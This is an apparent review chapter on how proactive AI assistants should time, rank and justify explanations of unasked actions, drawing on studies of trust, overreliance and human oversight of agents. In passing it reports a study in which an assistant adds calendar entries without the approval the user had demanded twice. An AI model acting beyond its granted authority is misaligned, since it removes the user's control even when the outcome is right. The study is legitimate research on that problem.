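Reversibility matters most when there is time to wait. If Ruth is asleep and the client meeting is a week away, a preview can stay on her phone until morning without harm. The assistant should not treat her silence as consent, because she hasn't seen the message. Holding the action makes the preview a request for approval, which gives her more control than an explanation alone.

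Previewing an action that is easy to reverse often causes more trouble than it saves. Ruth would have to stop what she was doing to consider a change that she could undo later with one tap. But an action usually stays easy to reverse only for a limited time. Suppose the assistant moves Omar's meeting at noon, while Ruth is giving a presentation that ends at one, and at five Omar plans to buy a train ticket for Friday. The assistant can wait until one to tell her. If her presentation lasted until six, the assistant should interrupt her or leave the meeting alone, because by six Omar would have bought the ticket and would lose its price if the meeting were moved back. An agent choosing when to explain therefore has to estimate when the user will next be free and how long the action can still be reversed without much trouble or expense.

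Urgent actions leave time for only a short explanation. When a car is about to brake, the driver has no time to listen to its reasoning. "Obstacle ahead" is enough for the moment, and the driver can look up the rest after parking. Similarly, if Ruth is in a taxi and her assistant changes the route, "Accident ahead, going via the ring road" gives her the chance to object before the turn.

If she is absent, the agent can't assume she will remember what was going on when it acted. A later explanation should start with what changed and whether she can still reverse it, then give the trigger and the reason. She needs to know "Omar is now on Friday at ten; you can move him back until five" more urgently than how the assistant found the free slot.

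The last row of the table is the hardest. If Ruth's flight is cancelled while she is in the air on an earlier leg, the last seat on the next flight may be gone before she lands. She cannot read a preview in time, and if the assistant buys the seat and explains afterwards, she may be unable to get a refund. The most useful explanation is the one she received weeks before, when she set up the assistant and learned that it could buy a replacement ticket up to a certain price. If she never agreed to that, the assistant should not buy the seat, but should tell her when she lands that it was available.

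## Which actions and choices need explaining, and how much?

Even if an agent times every explanation well, it can still give its user too many. Ruth's assistant may file emails, decline invitations, move meetings and draft replies all day, and she uses it so that she doesn't have to follow every step. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* already skip an agent's displayed reasoning or give up on it, because it takes too long or contains too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents mostly by spot checks and rules of thumb.

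Unnecessary explanations also take attention away from necessary ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical safety filters for a coding agent, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. Every routine action the second filter sends uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one, so that filter may be less safe than it seems.

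### What makes an action worth explaining

There are five good grounds for drawing an action to the user's attention: it would surprise the user, a mistake would do a lot of harm, the user could not easily reverse it, the agent was unsure, or it reaches other people. A simple calculation shows how they fit together. Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that Ruth notices the mistake when she reads the explanation, and *h* the trouble she can then still prevent. On average, reading the explanation saves her

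*q* × *d* × *h*

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that she notices 70% of mistakes.

| Unasked action | Chance it is wrong | Trouble Ruth can still prevent | Average saving from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving a newsletter | 2% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |
| Moving Omar's meeting | 10% | 30 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Emailing a client a new price | 3% | 10 hours | 12.6 minutes |
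| Buying a ticket with no refund, explained afterwards | 10% | None | None |

If each explanation takes half a minute to read, Ruth should skip the one about the newsletter and read the ones about the meeting and the client email. The client email deserves the most attention, although it is less likely to be wrong than the meeting move. If the agent has low confidence, *q* is probably high. The same is true if the action would surprise Ruth, since she may know something the agent doesn't. Higher stakes increase *h*, and so do effects on other people, because Ruth can restore her own calendar but can't make a client forget a price.

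Irreversibility can raise or lower *h*. It is a strong reason to explain before the purchase, when Ruth can still prevent the whole loss, but not afterwards, when she can prevent none of it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), which applies research on why people seek information, warns that users may ask for explanations because they wrongly assume they can still intervene. They feel more in control, but have used their attention without improving any decision. Even so, an explanation of the ticket could lead Ruth to change what the assistant may buy in future, a benefit the table leaves out.

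Surprise and stakes don't always go together. Suppose the assistant pays a supplier's invoice every month, and this month the invoice has new bank details. Ruth expects the payment, so an agent that explained only surprising actions would not mention it, even though the new details could indicate fraud. If the assistant books her usual lunch at a different café, she may be surprised although nothing is at stake. A one-sentence explanation could still be worthwhile, because it would correct her mental model.

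### Explaining before a surprise

Gervasio and colleagues became interested in surprise while building teams of autonomous agents at the research institute SRI International. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, the researchers would assume something had gone wrong, then discover that the agent had a good reason. They later listed seven triggers for explaining an action before it surprises someone. The table gives the expectation behind each trigger, with an example for Ruth's assistant.

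| Trigger | What the user expects | What Ruth's assistant could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| A break with past behaviour | The agent will act as it has before | "I usually move meetings that clash with flights, but Omar is only in town on Thursday, so I'm keeping this one" |
| An unusual situation | Normal operation | "The airport has closed, so I'm clearing your whole Thursday" |
| Information the user lacks | The agent knows what the user knows | "Your flight now lands at 3:30, so I'm moving Omar" |
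| A violated preference | The agent will follow stated preferences | "You avoid meetings before nine, but Omar can only do eight" |
| Options with the same effect | The agent will take the obvious one | "I'm booking the 2:10 train, which arrives at the same time as your usual 2:15" |
| A change of plan | The agent will follow its plan | "I'm leaving Friday's meetings for now to find you another flight" |
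| An indirect route to the goal | Each step will lead visibly towards the goal | "I'm checking hotel prices to see whether you could stay until Friday" |

The agent can estimate many of the user's expectations from common sense and its own records, so Gervasio and colleagues don't require it to have a detailed model of the user's beliefs. For example, the agent can compare a planned action with what it did in similar cases, or check how rarely the current circumstances occur.

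The list suits an agent whose user already expects it to be doing something. Any unasked action may surprise a new user of a proactive assistant, so the assistant should explain more at first. Once it has moved a dozen meetings for late flights, the next such move may need only a line in the log. The first time it moves a meeting with a client, it should still send Ruth a message, because she has never seen it do that.

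The evidence for the triggers comes from four people who tried to follow a team of simulated drones fighting fires and rescuing people. All four found the unprompted explanations useful, and one particularly valued those about anything counterintuitive or "a big change". Their questions showed that they also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities, which separate alerts might not cover.

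An agent can also watch for signs that an explanation is needed. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, suggest looking for confusion in a user's gaze, facial expression or speech, such as lowered eyebrows or an "um". Other signs they list are urgency, the agent's uncertainty, and a conflict between its beliefs and the user's. The proposal is untested, and an agent can't observe confusion when it acts while the user is away, so it has to predict what will surprise them.

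The explanation can be short. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants already knew what the robot had done, and an explanation that only named its action scored 1.53 out of 5 for usefulness, far below one that gave the circumstances behind the action. Ruth may not know that her meeting has moved, so the message to her needs to include both the action and the circumstances, but it rarely needs more unless she asks.

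### Ten minutes for 200 actions

Suppose Ruth's assistant takes 200 unasked actions a week, and six of them are wrong. Each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, and she notices 70% of the mistakes she reads about. Reading all 200 explanations would take 100 minutes, but she has only ten, which is enough for 20.

| What Ruth reads | Time | Wrong actions included | Mistakes noticed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
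| All 200 explanations | 100 minutes | 6 | 4.2 |
| 20 chosen at random | 10 minutes | 0.6 on average | 0.42 |
| The top 20 from a good ranking | 10 minutes | 4 | 2.8 |

If the 20 are chosen at random, each wrong action has a one in ten chance of being among them. On average, she reads explanations for 0.6 of the six wrong actions each week and notices 0.42 mistakes, or roughly one every two and a half weeks. If the assistant ranks its actions and places four of the six wrong ones in the top 20, she notices 2.8 a week in the same ten minutes. She would need another hour and a half to read the other 180 explanations, and would catch only 1.4 more mistakes.

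The assumption that Ruth would notice 70% of mistakes may be optimistic. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company checked answers that an agent had found on the web. They caught 39% to 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the software summarized the agent's work, and spent about five to nine minutes on each answer. Such answers are harder to check than a calendar change. If Ruth noticed only 40% of mistakes, she would still catch nearly seven times as many with the ranking (1.6 a week) as without it (0.24). But if each explanation took five minutes to check, she would have time for only two.

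The benefit depends on how well the ranking identifies likely mistakes. An assistant that ranks actions by its own confidence will put a confident mistake, such as a misread date, near the bottom. If the top 20 contained only two of the wrong actions, Ruth would notice 1.4 mistakes on average, and if the ranking were no better than chance, she would be back to 0.42. The ranking also needs to account for harm, because one wrong email to a client can matter more than four misplaced newsletters.

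People don't fully agree about harm, either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. So a ranking based on the average reviewer's judgment could be wrong for Ruth, who may care little about internal meetings but a lot about anything that reaches one particular client.

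Ruth also can't discover what the ranking misses if she reads only the top of it. She could give five of her 20 places to actions chosen at random from the rest. Those five would seldom contain a mistake in a given week, so she would catch fewer mistakes overall, but over a year she would check 260 actions that the assistant had ranked low. If several were wrong in the same way, she would know that the ranking tends to miss that kind of mistake.

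If Ruth uses several agents, they should rank their explanations together in one list. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical study of agents that question the same person, concludes that software should coordinate those questions centrally and charge each one for the attention it uses. Explanations take up the same attention. If five agents each sent Ruth their 20 most important explanations, reading them would take her 50 minutes, even if one of the agents had done nothing worth reading about.

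### Choices inside a requested task

Even a good ranking of actions can leave out the choices an agent makes along the way. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm sensitive actions, such as placing an order, but still frustrated participants when it picked one of several valid options without consulting them. By the time an agent asks a shopper to confirm an order, it may already have chosen the seller, product model and delivery date.

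Such choices are easy to miss. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 12 people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the runs, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price, and only two of the 12 users noticed. Nobody had mentioned residency, so the assumption didn't contradict the request.

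An agent could turn every such choice into a question. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a coding assistant that does this systematically. Its users made about three times as many design decisions as people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and one user thought they would have missed at least five decisions without it. But people who make more decisions don't always make better ones, and a user who has to answer every question can't leave the agent to work alone.

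In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (October 2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues present Sidecar, an alternative that shows the agent's choices without stopping it. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched an agent work to catch mistakes, but participants mostly found its running record impossible to follow. Sidecar is a panel beside the agent's chat that analyses the conversation, the agent's displayed reasoning and the unfinished product, then offers short cards. A decision card names a choice the agent made that the user had not specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Another kind suggests a direction the user could explore. Users can open a card, ask about it or ignore it, and Sidecar does not change the agent's work by itself.

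Sixteen people from a large technology company then spent about 15 minutes on each of two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos, and half built small web tools.

| While the agent worked | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away" (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
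| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |
| "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 6 |

Sidecar clearly kept people's attention on the task, but it required more mental effort. Whether it made them more aware of unasked choices is less clear, since the difference in the last row was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.242). In interviews, though, six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realized from the cards that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Participants opened 40% of the 112 cards. Novelty may explain some of the attention, and the study can't separate the effect of the decision cards from that of the chat.

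Which choices to show also depends on the user. One designer was shown real gaps in an algorithm but considered them irrelevant because she had deliberately left the algorithm to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and font. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but felt caught in a loop when new cards arrived before they had dealt with the last one.

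Naming a choice doesn't tell the user what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose showing people the alternatives after the work is finished. They tested the idea on data analysis, where reasonable choices of statistical model or control variables can lead to opposite results. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered one question about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and another about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys.

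For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which always gave the highest or lowest result of the nine available. For the other, they saw either three of the nine analyses or all of them, laid out so that they could compare the choices and results. They gave their best estimate of the answer before and after. The researchers measured deference by how far people moved towards a result they had seen:

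weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring a result, and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone whose estimate starts at 0 and moves to 7 after seeing a result of 10 has given that result a weight of 0.7. People gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight when they saw alternatives (likely range 0.15 to 0.41), and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results.

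They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and reported a higher mental load, from both the material and the way it was presented. Seeing nine analyses instead of three reduced deference by a further 0.08 and took another 26 seconds, but both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no difference. Three well-chosen alternatives may therefore provide much of the benefit.

People seldom thought of alternatives unaided. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or factor, and another ten mentioned changing one without saying how. Inviting users to question an agent's choices is therefore not enough, because many won't know what else it could have done.

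The experiment made deference especially risky by choosing an extreme result for the single analysis. There was no correct answer, so moving towards the middle was not necessarily an improvement. Human experts had worked out the reasonable alternatives, whereas an agent would have to find them itself and might leave out the one that mattered.

Still, the experiment suggests showing the choices for which another reasonable option would have changed the result. If Ruth says "move my meeting with Omar", she doesn't need to know that the assistant began its message with "Hi" instead of "Hello", but she should know that it chose Friday over Monday if the budget they were going to discuss must be signed before Friday. A card during the run could let her pick another day before Omar receives the invitation. If she is away, the assistant can include the alternative in its report: "I chose Friday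 at ten. Monday was also free, but you would have lost the room."

### Why a long run needs an account of its course

Even when an assistant shows every important choice, the user may not see how an early one affected the later ones. Suppose the assistant records at nine that Ruth's delayed flight will land at half past three, and spends the morning rearranging her week around that. At ten the airline restores the original time, but the assistant doesn't update its record. It gives the same sensible explanation for each later change, that her flight is late. Someone who checked those explanations one by one might find nothing odd, because none of them mentions the missed update.

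Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that what needs explaining in such cases is the agent's whole trajectory, which they write as

*τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T)

At each step, *s* is the agent's internal state, including what it has recorded so far, *a* is its action, and *o* is what it observes in return. In Ruth's case, the airline's second email is an observation that should have changed the state but didn't. The messaging agent used SHAP to find the reason for a single prediction. Such methods show what influenced one output and cannot locate a fault that develops over many steps.

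To test this, Chaduvula and colleagues examined 50 runs of an agent handling airline customer-service tasks. A separate AI model checked the logs for six kinds of problem, without knowing which runs had succeeded. It found inconsistent tracking of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. When the researchers applied SHAP to the six kinds of problem, it ranked their importance across all the runs sensibly, but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong.

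These are correlations from a small test of an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and the study did not measure whether people understood the agent better. In a second test, on web research, state tracking did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones, but only two runs succeeded, so the comparison is weak. The way errors build up during a run is a stronger reason to explain its course than these percentages are.

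Such an account can't be a full list of steps, but a tidy summary can hide the faulty step. When Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues compared summaries of finished runs, people caught the fewest wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps. They caught the most with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the agent's assumptions, although each format was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

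The researchers then combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and tested it on 12 new people. Participants correctly judged 77% of the answers, only slightly more than the 73% with the ordinary record. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements were partly responsible. The marks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark.

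A useful account of Ruth's rearranged week would give the aim as the assistant understood it, the information everything else depended on, the points where the plan changed, and anything the assistant looked for but did not find. If the assistant told her, "I rearranged six meetings because your flight was due at 3:30, last checked at nine," she would have a good chance of catching the mistake, because she could compare the time with the airline's latest email. If she wanted more detail, she could open any meeting and see the steps behind it.

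Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose three types of explanation for agents that carry out long tasks, especially when several agents share the work:

| Type | What it explains | For Ruth's week |
|---|---|---|
| Action-process | What the system did, in what order and why, and which agent did it | One agent checked her email, another found free times, and a third wrote to Omar |
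| Uncertainty | What the system assumed or did not know, and where the result is least reliable | It assumed that Omar could travel on Friday |
| Coordination | How the agents divided the work, whether they were independent, and how they settled disagreements | All three relied on the same airline email |

They recommend showing the user the planned steps before the work starts, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding, and reporting uncertainty during or after the work. Coordination between agents needs its own explanation because people may take agreement as evidence that the agents are right. If three of Ruth's agents agree that she will be late, she may assume that each checked independently, but all three may have used the same outdated email.

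Jang and Sundar's position paper has no user data, so it doesn't show that people need exactly these types of explanation or would understand them better than a simpler report. They warn that too much explanation can overwhelm users and weaken their oversight, and they criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for showing more steps than people can review. They propose letting users choose which types they see and when, but users could easily choose badly. If Ruth asked for coordination explanations only when her agents disagreed, she would get none when all three agreed because they had relied on the same outdated email.

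## Do explanations make people trust a proactive agent, and should they?

An explanation can increase a user's trust in an agent without giving them a better reason to trust it, as when Ruth's three agents agree only because they all rely on the same outdated email. Whether explanations raise trust is therefore a separate question from whether they help users match their trust to the agent's reliability.

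Suppose Ruth's assistant gets 95% of its changes to internal meetings right but only 60% of its changes to client meetings, and she trusts it equally with both. A fluent, friendly message after each change might raise her trust in general, and she would then leave more client meetings to the assistant and end up with more mistakes. If the message showed the email behind each change, she might spot the mistakes with clients and stop letting it move those meetings, which would leave her better off even though her average trust would fall.

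### How initiative affects trust

The do-it-yourself robot described earlier was part of a series of experiments on initiative and trust. Kraus and colleagues divided 42 people, mostly students, among the robot's four initiative levels, with ten or eleven at each. Everyone planned a nesting box and a wall candle holder, choosing one of four methods for each step and scoring up to 30 points per choice. The robot always recommended the best method. After each project, participants rated their trust in the robot and qualities such as its competence and reliability.

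People rated the robot that only notified them as more competent and reliable than the one that made choices for them. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the four levels. After the first project, people who had received notifications or suggestions trusted the robot more than they had said they trusted autonomous systems in general. Trust did not change significantly among people whose robot intervened.

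Later summaries can make this result sound more favourable to high initiative than it was. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes the experiment as showing that proactive behaviour can make a system seem more competent and reliable, which was true of notifications but not of interventions. The robot gave a reason every time it intervened, yet people rated it below the robot that only offered help, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that an agent can act at the highest initiative level and still earn trust by explaining itself. It also doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because no group had a robot that intervened without giving a reason. Kraus and colleagues also excluded ratings of how understandable the robot was from their main analysis, because the spread of those ratings differed too much between groups.

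A larger experiment tested whether the right level of initiative depends on the situation. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*, showed 163 people interactive videos of a household robot called Kurt. In one scene, the user leaves a half-read newspaper on the table to answer the phone, and a highly proactive Kurt starts to tidy it away. In another, Kurt finds an empty bottle. Four versions of Kurt each kept to one level of initiative throughout, while an adaptive version used the level the researchers considered appropriate for each scene. For example, it waited to be asked about the newspaper but threw away the bottle unasked.

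The researchers subtracted each person's general trust in autonomous systems from their trust in Kurt. The table gives the averages at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Kurt's behaviour | General trust in autonomous systems | Trust in Kurt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for requests | 4.97 | 5.12 | +0.15 |
| Notifies | 5.10 | 5.22 | +0.12 |
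| Suggests | 5.26 | 5.37 | +0.11 |
| Intervenes | 5.01 | 4.79 | −0.22 |
| Adapts to the scene | 4.83 | 5.26 | +0.43 |

Kraus and colleagues conclude that adapting to people's expectations increases trust. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because no version differed significantly from any other once they corrected for multiple comparisons. The adaptive group also started with the lowest general trust, so it had the most room to rise. If starting trust is not subtracted, the version that made suggestions scores slightly higher than the adaptive one. The version that intervened scores lowest either way.

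Even so, trust in the intervening version rose significantly between the newspaper scene and the end. Its initiative level had not changed, but throwing away an empty bottle was something most people would want. It was also hard to guess what people wanted. The researchers had assumed that nobody would want help with the newspaper, but 65% of the people who used the version that waited for requests asked it to help.

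An agent can even lose trust while getting better results. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) used data from 308 people to simulate players of a business management game, then ran 500 games with each kind of assistant. The assistant that made decisions for the player achieved the best results but the lowest trust, 2.46 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for the one that waited for requests. In the paper's sample dialogue, this assistant gives a reason for its decision. The trust scores are predictions from a model that matched real people's ratings only moderately well, but they agree with the robot experiments. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a study of a tutoring robot, also agrees with those experiments, since trust grew at every level of initiative except intervention.

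The do-it-yourself robot and the game assistant had the best answer in every version, so differences in competence don't explain why people trusted the intervening versions less. People probably trusted them less because they had lost the final decision, and an explanation doesn't give it back. The simulated car in the study by Du and colleagues, which people trusted most when it explained itself in advance, also always acted reasonably. Such studies can show whether an explanation raises trust in a good system, but not whether it would lower trust in a bad one.

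### What people expect of a proactive system

People's expectations also affect how much initiative they will trust. For *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems* (2020), Meurisch, Müller and colleagues collected 3,168 survey responses from 272 people. Software tracked participants' situations and sent them short surveys at relevant moments, so they answered about circumstances they were actually in. According to *The New Social Image*, participants were generally open to proactive support, but how much they wanted varied with their personality, their background and the area of life. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) adds that participants expected such systems to balance initiative with control, transparency and awareness of context.

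Transparency is only one of the things people expect. Zargham and colleagues also observe that users typically prefer to keep control and want a system to take little initiative at first, though this can increase as they become familiar with it. If Ruth's assistant explains its first few changes well, she may let it do more. But if it starts out taking more initiative than she wanted, an explanation can't make up for that.

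### Trust after a correct action without permission

An agent can also lose trust by acting without permission, even when the action turns out well. Oh and colleagues asked 30 frequent users of AI models, most of them students, to read logs of four assistants over a simulated week and imagine being the user. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On Day 2 the assistant proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On Day 3 the user repeats the instruction. On Day 4 the assistant adds another session and a reminder without asking, then reports both and notes that it has changed no other events. The session covers the right material and doesn't clash with anything.

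Every outcome in the four logs was correct. The assistants differed only in whether they acted at the initiative level the user had chosen. One always did, one kept making suggestions when the user had told it to go ahead, one kept acting when the user required approval, and one was inconsistent. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after reading up to Day 2, Day 4 and Day 7.

| Earlier action | Next action | Average change in trust |
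|---|---|---|
| At the chosen level | At the chosen level | +0.17 |
| At the chosen level | At the wrong level | −1.86 |
| At the wrong level | At the wrong level | −0.44 |
| At the wrong level | At the chosen level | +1.27 |

After a single lapse, a return to good behaviour did not fully restore trust. When an assistant followed the user's wishes, then ignored them, then followed them again, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although people rated the last action highly appropriate (4.71). One participant saw no "major harm in the end" but trusted the assistant less because it had not done things the way the user requested.

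These results suggest that people distinguish between trusting an agent to do a task well and trusting it to stay within its authority. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes an agent's intelligence from its "civility", which includes respecting the boundaries a user sets. Ruth might trust her assistant to find a good time for any meeting, but not to leave her client meetings alone.

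However, participants gave one overall rating, and the instructions told them to consider the assistant's predictability and consistency as well as its accuracy. An assistant that ignores an instruction the user has given twice is less reliable in one respect, so the drop in trust may have been well calibrated. To find out, researchers would need to ask people separately how much they trust the agent's work and how much they trust it to follow the limits they set, then compare each answer with the agent's record.

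Participants minded overstepping more than unnecessary questions. When the user required approval, in 68.3% of comparisons participants chose an assistant that asked but left out a detail over one that did all the work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, they chose the assistant that went ahead but left out a detail in only 15.0% of comparisons, and otherwise preferred the one that asked unnecessarily but did all the work. Unnecessary questions could still damage trust. One participant "stopped trusting" an assistant that repeatedly asked for approval it had been told not to seek.

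The assistant in the language-class log accurately reported its Day 4 action, so openness about an action does not make up for lacking permission. It did not explain why it had skipped the confirmation, and the researchers did not test whether a reason would have helped. Most reasons probably wouldn't have. "The slot was free" would explain the choice of time but not the decision to act without asking. A reason would help if the user had given permission and forgotten, because the assistant could remind them.

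All these findings come from people who read invented logs for less than an hour and had none of their own appointments at stake. Someone who has relied on an assistant for months might forgive a lapse more easily, or might mind it more because they had stopped checking its work.

### Explanations and wrong advice

The best evidence on how explanations affect trust in a system that makes mistakes comes from research on AI advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer logic questions from law school admission tests with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

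Overreliance can grow while the overall result appears to improve. In an invented example, Ruth's assistant proposes 100 calendar changes, of which 80 are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals Ruth accepts | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong proposals Ruth accepts | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82 | 83 |

With explanations, Ruth makes one more correct decision overall and would probably report more trust, but she also accepts five more wrong changes. If accepting a wrong change causes twice as much trouble as missing a good one, her total trouble rises from 28 units (8 good changes missed and 10 wrong ones accepted) to 32 (2 good changes missed and 15 wrong ones accepted).

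One reply is that people rely on wrong answers because checking them takes more effort than it seems worth, so an explanation should help if it makes checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer themselves, but reduced overreliance in hard mazes when they let people quickly see where the proposed route went wrong.

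Explanations from language models can both mislead people and help them catch errors. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, because these gave them a way to detect the error. A well-written explanation without sources or contradictions may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

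Even helping people check an agent's work can backfire. The checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested in 2026 made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps partly because its check marks came from the agent's own record. To make checking easy, an explanation has to point people to evidence the agent did not produce, such as the airline's latest message about Ruth's flight.

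Evidence that is easy to check helps only with the errors it can reveal. Ruth can't tell from the airline's message whether the assistant guessed her wishes wrong, so the assistant also needs to state its assumption, such as "I assumed you want to be there in person". To check whether the assistant had permission, she needs to see the instruction or setting it relied on.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of trust in unasked actions

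In experiments on advice, the person often gives a first answer, sees the system's answer, and then accepts or rejects it. This makes it easy for researchers to count how often people accept wrong answers, or to measure how far they move towards the system's answer, as in the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment on deference.

Some unrequested help still fits this structure. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), an AI system starts a conversation about a user's content feed, for instance by pointing out that 70% of it is about food, and offers some options. Nothing changes until the user clicks. People felt about as much in control as when they started the conversation themselves. Because the system still only offers advice, researchers can count what people accept.

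When Ruth's assistant moves a meeting unasked, researchers have no initial answer from her to compare with its decision, because she may not have known there was a clash. The assistant also doesn't ask her to accept the change. If the meeting stays on Friday, an acceptance rate would count that as trust whether she checked the change and agreed with it, trusted the assistant without checking, decided that a small mistake wasn't worth correcting, or never saw the message.

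Reversing an action is also harder than rejecting advice. If Ruth turns down a proposed change, Omar never hears of it, but if she reverses one the assistant has already made, she has to send him a second invitation and perhaps an apology. She may leave a mistake in place even though it makes her trust the assistant less. A low reversal rate may therefore reflect the trouble of reversing changes rather than trust in the assistant.

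Questionnaires avoid this problem but measure only what people think of the system. Kraus and colleagues use a common definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which is about agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, participants answer a questionnaire on whether they find a system predictable, can count on it, and are wary of it. Such ratings help to explain people's behaviour but do not show whether they would notice a wrong action.

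AI models can't replace human participants in studies of trust. Oh and colleagues also had AI judges rate how much a simulated user would trust different agents. The judges gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, though it matched the user's preferred level of initiative only 52.4% of the time. Across the tests, the judges' trust ratings correlated strongly with the quality of an agent's work (0.70) but only weakly with whether it acted at the preferred level (0.23). The human participants penalized agents much more heavily for not acting at the preferred level.

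### Errors noticed, errors reversed and authority changed

For an agent that acts unasked, three outcomes are more informative than acceptance: how many of its errors the user notices, how many the user reverses in time, and how the user changes what the agent may do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers compare two styles of explanation over 100 unasked calendar changes, ten of which are wrong. One style gives a short, confident reason, and the other adds a link to the evidence and states what the agent assumed.

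| Outcome | Confident reason | Reason with evidence and assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Changes left in place | 97 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Errors noticed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Errors reversed in time | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct changes reversed by mistake | 1 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| Authority over client meetings | Still acts unasked | Must ask first |

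Trust ratings were higher with the confident style, and users left more changes in place. With the other style, users noticed more than twice as many errors and withdrew authority where the assistant was unreliable, but they also reversed two more correct changes. Researchers have to count these mistaken reversals too, because otherwise an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would score well.

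Comparing how many errors users noticed with how many they reversed shows whether the explanation came early enough. With the second style, users noticed seven errors but reversed only five in time, so an earlier explanation might have let them reverse the other two. If users had noticed only five, the researchers should have looked at what the explanation contained and whether anyone read it. Researchers also need to ask users what they noticed, because a user may notice an error and decide not to reverse it.

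Changing what an agent may do without asking is the closest equivalent to accepting or rejecting advice, but it applies to future actions. If Ruth's trust is well calibrated, she will let the assistant keep moving internal meetings and require it to ask about client ones. Researchers should therefore record authority for each kind of action, so that they can distinguish a user who restricts only client meetings after the assistant mishandles one from a user who restricts everything. Both have withdrawn authority, but only the first has matched it to the assistant's record.

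Existing studies measure parts of this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues counted the wrong answers people caught, but the users in those studies had requested the work. In the household experiment by Kraus and colleagues, people could stop Kurt during an unrequested action, and the researchers recorded how often people went along with what it did. But people could also stop Kurt from doing something useful, so stopping it did not necessarily mean correcting an error.

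Researchers have studied authority a little more. Participants who tried SpotMe chose what it could observe and do unasked, but only once, at the end of a single session. Oh and colleagues asked participants whether they would want an assistant to propose the next review session or simply add it. That is closer to a decision about authority than a trust rating is, but the choice was hypothetical and concerned someone else's calendar.

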